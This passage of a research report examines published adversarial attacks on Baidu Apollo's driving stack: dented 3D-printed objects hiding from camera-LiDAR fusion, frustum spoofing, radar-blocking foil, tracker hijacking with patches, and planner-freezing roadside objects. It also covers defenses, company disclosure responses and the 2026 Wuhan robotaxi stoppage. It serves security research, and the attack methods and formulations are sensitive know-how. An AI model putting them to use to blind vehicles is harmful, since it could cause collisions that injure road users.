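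Apollo runs separate neural networks on the camera image and the point cloud and combines their detections using fixed rules. If neither network detects the cone, the rules cannot restore it. The team counted an attack as successful only when both networks missed the object.

Let *S* be the original object and *S′* the altered one. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

average over *t* of *L*ₐ(*t*(*S′*)) + *λ* × *L*ᵣ(*S′*, *S*), subject to Δ(*S′*, *S*) ≤ *ε*

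The term *L*ₐ adds up the two networks' confidence that an object is present. Each *t* is a random shift or rotation, so that the shape works from more than one position. *L*ᵣ penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print and look odd, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. *ε* is the farthest each corner of the digital model may move in any direction, usually 2 centimetres.

To compute gradients through the whole chain, the team used smooth simulations of the camera and LiDAR, and improved on the smooth point count in LiDAR-Adv's simplest form. For example, a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) in a grid of one-unit cells centred on whole numbers lies inside the cell centred on (1, 1, 0). Simple weighting by distance assigns that cell only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 of the point and spreads the rest over its neighbours. A steeper curve assigns the cell nearly all of the point and still gives the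 optimizer a gradient to follow. The other grid features, such as average height and intensity, follow from the same calculation.

### What MSF-ADV achieved

Cao, Wang and colleagues first placed the objects digitally in 100 scenes from KITTI, 7 metres ahead of the car. They tested four pairings of camera and LiDAR networks from Apollo and Autoware. Both networks in each pairing missed the altered cone and bench every time, and a child's toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes. The 105 people surveyed generally found the altered cone as innocent-looking as the original.

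The physical tests were more limited. Early in the project, the team manually drove a real car with a 64-beam LiDAR around an altered, 3D-printed 75-centimetre cube and ran the Apollo 2.5 detector on the scans. The detector missed the cube in 107 of 108 frames (99.1%). It also missed an ordinary box of the same size in 15 of 99 frames. The test did not involve a camera, and the team later lost access to the car.

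The researchers tested the attack on both sensors together only in miniature, using a 3D-printed cone at less than a sixth of full size, a paper road, a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR. Across 20 positions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against the Apollo 5.5 networks and 85% of the time with the older LiDAR network substituted. At full scale, these positions would be only 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. The team estimated a braking distance of 7 metres at 25 miles per hour, so a car at that speed would have to start braking before it came within the tested range. The test is decent evidence that a printed shape can fool real sensors, but weaker evidence that it would cause a crash.

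In tests of the full driving system in the LGSVL simulator, Apollo 5.0 drove at 30 km/h and hit the altered cone in all 100 runs. It stopped for a normal cone in all 100. Hitting a light plastic cone would do little harm, but an attacker could make the object heavy or use it to conceal a hazard.

### Weak points and defenses

MSF-ADV is a white-box attack, and its success depends heavily on access to the networks' internals. The team compared it with a genetic algorithm, which tries many shapes and keeps the best without using the networks' gradients. The algorithm succeeded in only 9% of scenes, even with twice as many candidate shapes, and random dents of similar size succeeded in 8%.

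An attacker could instead design the object on one system and use it against another. This worked about 75% of the time across the four pairings, but many of them shared a camera or LiDAR network, so a company's private system could be much harder to fool.

None of the tests covered radar, although Apollo had included it in fusion since at least version 3.0. Cao, Wang and colleagues argue that the altered shape might affect radar too, but that adding radar could still make the attack harder.

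The researchers tried six defenses. Four altered the sensor data before detection. The best of these, median smoothing, reduced attack success to 66% without affecting detection of the normal cone, but an attacker who knew about the smoothing could probably adapt to it. The other two retrained the detection model, which the team could test only on YOLOv3 because Baidu had not released Apollo's training data. Adding altered objects to the training data reduced success to 69%, and a more elaborate form of adversarial training reduced it only to 95%. The team also suggested adding cameras and LiDARs with different viewpoints, but did not test this.

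MSF-ADV's tests covered only fusion by fixed rules. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports an attack on neural networks that combine camera and LiDAR data directly. The attack used only the camera and compromised all five models tested, cutting their average score on a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.824 to 0.353.

### Fooling fusion without touching the camera

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence in favour of fusion, although it also presents an attack that defeats it. The study first tested ordinary laser spoofing, which adds a fake car where the camera sees nothing. Fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded against some fusion systems.

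The researchers then placed the false points along the camera's line of sight to a real car. A single camera image shows an object's direction but does not directly measure its distance. Points in front of or behind the real car therefore still match the camera's detection, and the software may report the car at the wrong distance. This is called the frustum attack, after the widening region of space that a box in a camera image covers.

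The attacker needs only the rough position of a real vehicle and no knowledge of the software. All eight detection systems tested were vulnerable, including five that used fusion, one of them Apollo's. Hallyburton and colleagues also used the attack over successive frames to mislead Apollo's tracking and control in LGSVL. CARLO, the defense that checks whether laser beams pass through a supposed car, did not reliably stop the attack. MSF-ADV shows that one object can corrupt both sensors, but the frustum attack suggests that an attacker may not need to corrupt both.

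### Adding radar

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, extended single-object attacks to three sensors. Their object is a piece of cardboard with a colour patch and metal foil. The patch misleads the camera's neural network, and the object's surface blocks or adds LiDAR points. The foil reflects radar waves away from the receiver, so the echo from a vehicle behind it can be too weak for the radar to detect, even if the foil does not cover the whole vehicle.

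On a real self-driving testbed, two small objects were enough to keep a vehicle continuously hidden from the fusion system. Zhu and colleagues also evaluated the attack on Apollo and found that it could lead to collisions. They propose using drones to hold the objects in place, and assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the fusion system and can choose the location in advance. These conditions are demanding, but the result makes it hard to assume that attackers cannot interfere with radar. The researchers also developed a way to measure how much a fusion system depends on each sensor, so that designers can identify systems in which one or two sensors effectively decide the outcome.

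## Joint research with Baidu and Baidu's response to outside findings, 2019–2026

Most of the attacks on perception described so far make a detector miss a real object or report a false one. Whether the car then behaves dangerously depends on the software that processes the detector's output. Baidu's security researchers studied this question with Qi Alfred Chen, a computer scientist at UC Irvine who also worked on AVGuardian and FusionRipper.

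### Why a brief detection error may not matter

A self-driving car's tracker links detections from successive camera frames into tracks, which record each object's position and velocity. The car's later modules rely on these tracks rather than on individual detections. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a joint project of X-Lab and UC Irvine, presented the first attack on this process.

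For each new frame, a Kalman filter (a type of algorithm Apollo also uses for localization) predicts where a tracked object should now be. If a newly detected box overlaps the predicted one enough, the tracker matches the two and updates the object's position and velocity. To filter out errors, the tracker starts a track only after detecting an object for *H* frames and deletes it only after *R* frames without a match. Earlier researchers had recommended 0.2 seconds for *H* and 2 seconds for *R*, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

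An attacker who only hides a car from the detector must therefore do so for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues concluded that such an attack needs a success rate above 98%, because a single detection in 60 frames preserves the track (59/60 is 98.3%). No published attack came close to that rate. Even at 98.3%, if the attack's failures were independent from frame to frame, it would hide the car for 60 consecutive frames only about 36% of the time.

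The 98% figure depends heavily on the threshold, though. Jia and colleagues note that real systems, including Apollo, usually use smaller values than recommended. They also tested an *R* of 5 frames, for which the same arithmetic gives 80%.

### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues avoided the problem by moving the detected box instead of just erasing it. For example, an attacker could put a printed patch on the back of a car that makes the detector lose the car's real box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches this false box to the car's existing track and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the detector finds the real car again, but the track has drifted too far away to match it. The false track can survive for another *R* frames, and the real car stays untracked for *H* frames.

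The attacker wants the largest shift that the tracker will still accept. If *d* is the real box, *δ* the shift, *k* the existing track and *p* the patch, the problem is to choose *δ* to

maximise *M*(*d* + *δ*, *k*), subject to *M*(*d* + *δ*, *k*) ≤ *λ* and overlap(*d* + *δ*, *p*) > *γ*

*M* is the matching cost, which rises as the box and the track overlap less, and *λ* is the highest cost at which the tracker still makes the match. The second condition keeps the false box partly over the patch, because a patch influences the detector most strongly nearby. A second optimization then finds the patch's pixels. The patch has to create the false box in the first frame only. After that, erasing the real box is enough, because the track already has a false velocity.

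As with FusionRipper, a mechanism meant to reduce errors rejects correct data. The team described two uses. A patch on a parked car can make it appear to pull out into the road, and this phantom could last two seconds, long enough to trigger an emergency stop. A patch on the car ahead can make it appear to leave the lane, but the real car goes untracked for only about 0.2 seconds after the attack ends. At 50 km/h the following car travels less than 3 metres in that time, so the parked-car attack looks like the greater threat.

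The researchers tested the attack on 20 clips chosen from 100 random ones in Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving videos. On average, the attack needed to fool the detector for only two or three consecutive frames. A single frame was enough in 30% to 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave new detections. With three frames, hijacking succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while X-Lab's attack from its 2018 Black Hat talk, which only erased the box, succeeded at most 25% of the time.

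These tests altered recorded video and did not involve a printed patch or a car reacting to the result. They used YOLOv3 and the team's own tracker, which matches boxes by overlap as Apollo does but is not Apollo's code. The result is good evidence of a weakness in this type of tracker, but it does not show how Apollo would drive.

*Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) has six authors, four of whom used Baidu email addresses in 2019. When the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it listed only Zhenyu Zhong at X-Lab. Tao Wei, who had headed the lab, gave Peking University as his affiliation.

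### PASS and the stop-sign test

Zhong and four colleagues at Baidu Security continued the work with UC Irvine. With researchers at the University at Buffalo, they surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defenses for self-driving AI. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that only about 25% of the work included any system-level evaluation. The figure was 7.4% for camera object detection, the most studied target, and 100% for comparable research on drones.

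One reason is that a self-driving test car can cost $250,000. The group therefore built PASS (Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security), which connects driving software to a simulated car and road. Researchers can add a doctored object to the scene, alter the sensor data on its way to the software, or replace a software component. PASS then records collisions and traffic violations as well as detection errors. Baidu staff had a leading part in the project. Five people from Baidu Security and two from UC Irvine, including Hu and Shen, presented an early version. They hoped other researchers would help build a common platform.

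To demonstrate PASS, the group tested three published attacks that use altered stop signs to fool a camera. Nobody had tested any of them on a complete driving system. The simulated car approached an intersection at 10 to 30 mph, under up to nine combinations of light and weather.

The group built a simpler driving system instead of using Apollo, although PASS supports Apollo. The system had a detector, a tracker, a planner and a controller, and it came in three variants, one of which also received the sign's location from a map. The tracker ran at 20 frames per second and deleted a sign after 40 missed frames, which is again two seconds.

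All three attacks did well when tested on the detector alone, but two of them, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) and Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB), never made the car run the stop sign. The third, ShapeShifter, did so only at 10 mph and in only two of the three variants.

The tracker explains most of this, because the car usually detected the sign from far away and was still tracking it when the attack became effective at close range. Speed mattered partly because the planner brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, so a car has to start braking about 3 metres before the sign at 10 mph, but about 26 metres before it at 30 mph. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but in only about 60% to 74% within 30 metres. A slow car therefore spent long enough in the range where the attack worked for the tracker to drop the sign before the car needed to brake.

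The evidence is weaker for SIB than for the other two. Its inventors had not released their code, and Shen and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance, so they made the simulated detector fail at the rates the inventors had reported, which ranged from 32% to 94% depending on distance. If a real SIB sign causes many failures in a row, this simulation could underestimate the attack's effect.

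The result also depends on the tracker keeping a missing object for two seconds. If Apollo drops missing objects sooner, as Jia and colleagues suggest, an attack with an altered sign would be easier. The test shows convincingly that a high success rate against a detector does not guarantee a traffic violation, but it does not show that Apollo would have stopped.

To check the simulator against reality, Shen and colleagues also drove past a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times on a closed road at 10 mph and compared the detector's confidence with that in a matching simulation. The average correlation was 0.75, which is reassuring for this attack at this speed, but they did not check the higher speeds.

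*SoK* promised a full release of PASS, and more than 100 teams used an early version in a security competition in 2021. But in November 2025, the paper's project page still offered the code only to a "selected group" of collaborators, who had to request access by email. There is no sign that a full public release followed.

### Making the planner stop for nothing

None of the attacks in the survey targeted prediction or planning. Several of the survey's UC Irvine authors examined planning in *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), this time without Baidu. They looked for situations in which harmless objects make a car stop or abandon a manoeuvre needlessly. Such situations have the same outcome as the freezing attack on Apollo at a red light, but require no laser or perception error.

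Their tool, PlanFuzz, places objects such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles and other vehicles around a simulated car. It follows rules about where an object should not affect the car's decisions. For example, a box beside the lane should not stop a car that has room to pass. PlanFuzz measures how close the planning code comes to breaking such a rule, then varies the arrangements that come closest.

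It found nine previously unknown flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Eight could prevent the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth could cause an emergency stop.

One flaw was in the Apollo 5.0 code that decides whether a lane is blocked. The code adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to every stationary obstacle, then checks whether the remaining gap is at least 2.11 metres, the width it uses for the car. If a lane is 2.8 metres wide and a box stands just outside each edge, the car would fit with almost 0.7 metres to spare, but the two margins leave a gap of only 2 metres, so Apollo treats the lane as blocked. Wan and colleagues confirmed that the flaw was still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. In simulation, boxes or bicycles entirely off the road could make a car stop permanently on an empty road.

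A flaw like this should be much easier to fix than a neural network that misses dented cones, because a developer can see the faulty rule in the code. But reducing the margin would also let the car pass closer to real obstacles.

### What companies did after disclosure

Both major attacks on sensor fusion led to large disclosure efforts. The FusionRipper team contacted 29 companies that were developing or testing self-driving cars. By August 2020, 17 had replied that they were investigating, and one of them was working on a fix, according to UC Irvine's *Security vulnerability in self driving cars unveils Achilles heel of sensor fusion* (2020). A few companies already had some protection against GPS spoofing, which would make the attack harder but not impossible. The team gave Synced (2021) the same figures five months later, so either little had changed or the count had not been updated.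 The team also advised companies to keep safety drivers in their cars.

By 18 May 2021, Cao and colleagues had told 31 companies about MSF-ADV, the attack with dented objects, and 19 had replied. Most of those 19 were still investigating whether the attack affected them, and some had met the researchers. The researchers' count from January 2022 is 18 replies, and they do not explain the difference.

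Neither team named the companies or published their replies. Baidu was very probably one of them, since both attacks used Apollo, but neither team's account confirms it. A limited search found no public reply from Baidu to either disclosure. The search did not cover Apollo's code history, Baidu's statements or the Chinese press, so Baidu may have replied or fixed something without much publicity. The Apollo team did reply to the AVGuardian researchers and confirmed their findings.

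Public lists of software vulnerabilities are of little help in judging Baidu's response to outside findings about Apollo. cve.yack.one's *Baidu* counts 21 flaws in 17 Baidu products, at least 15 of which are not Apollo, such as a web browser and keyboard software. Apollo could be listed under another vendor's name. These lists also mostly cover conventional software bugs, so Apollo's absence from even a complete list would reveal little about how Baidu handled attacks on Apollo's sensors.

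Baidu's researchers knew about the attacks. A Baidu Research employee co-wrote the MSF-ADV paper, and others had co-written LiDAR-Adv. The survey with five Baidu Security authors covers both FusionRipper and MSF-ADV, and lists camera-LiDAR fusion among the components that still had no effective defense in 2022. The survey is the closest thing to a public assessment from inside Baidu, but it comes from researchers rather than the people who run the robotaxis.

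### The Wuhan failure of March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in live traffic across Wuhan, some on elevated roads. This was the largest known failure of Baidu's robotaxis, and it did not resemble any of the attacks described above. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, while 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, gives 80 to 100.

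Police preliminarily attributed the incident to a system failure and reported no injuries, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) called it a failure of the cloud system, the remote servers that support the cars. The commentary by 数智研究社 says that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal-risk" routine that stopped them where they were. This is plausible, and one passenger reported that customer service had blamed a network fault, but it is not an official finding. By early September, Apollo Go had still not published the specific cause or what it had changed. None of these accounts reports an attack.

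The emergency arrangements also failed for some passengers. One was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, according to 数智研究社, and another told reporters that the car's help button repeatedly disconnected. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, reported that other vehicles had rear-ended stopped cars.

These collisions affect how the proposed defenses should be judged, because the FusionRipper team's main short-term advice was to detect an attack and make an emergency stop. Stopping may well be better than driving into oncoming traffic, but the Wuhan collisions showed that stopping in a live lane is also dangerous, especially when many cars do it at once. Shen and colleagues had noted in 2022 that no attack study had examined the link between self-driving cars and their remote operators, or attempts to make the driving software unavailable. The Wuhan cars may have failed in this neglected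 area, though nothing suggests that anyone attacked them.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. China allowed robotaxis again in July after a suspension of several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). By early August passengers could book cars in three Wuhan districts, though FintecDaily found that some users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. A draft national standard completed in June would require a self-driving system to handle unreliable communications without depending on remote help.

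### The current fleet

Despite the Wuhan suspension, Apollo Go is a large service. It was in 28 cities and had driven more than 240 million kilometres without a person at the wheel, according to Baidu's results for the second quarter of 2026, as reported by FintecDaily. In November, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said its safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if the company's claim is accurate, a record from ordinary driving is poor evidence of how the cars would cope with a deliberate attack.

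The robotaxis' software has also changed since most of the academic tests. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that commercial systems mostly used separate modules, and that single neural networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands were only for demonstrations. The current robotaxis run on the Apollo ADFM model, and it is unclear how much of the older chain of detector, tracker and planner remains. If the model has replaced those modules, researchers would have to retest attacks such as tracker hijacking and the roadside boxes, which depend on specific rules in them. False GPS signals and laser pulses could still reach the car's sensors, but the older results cannot show how the new software would respond.
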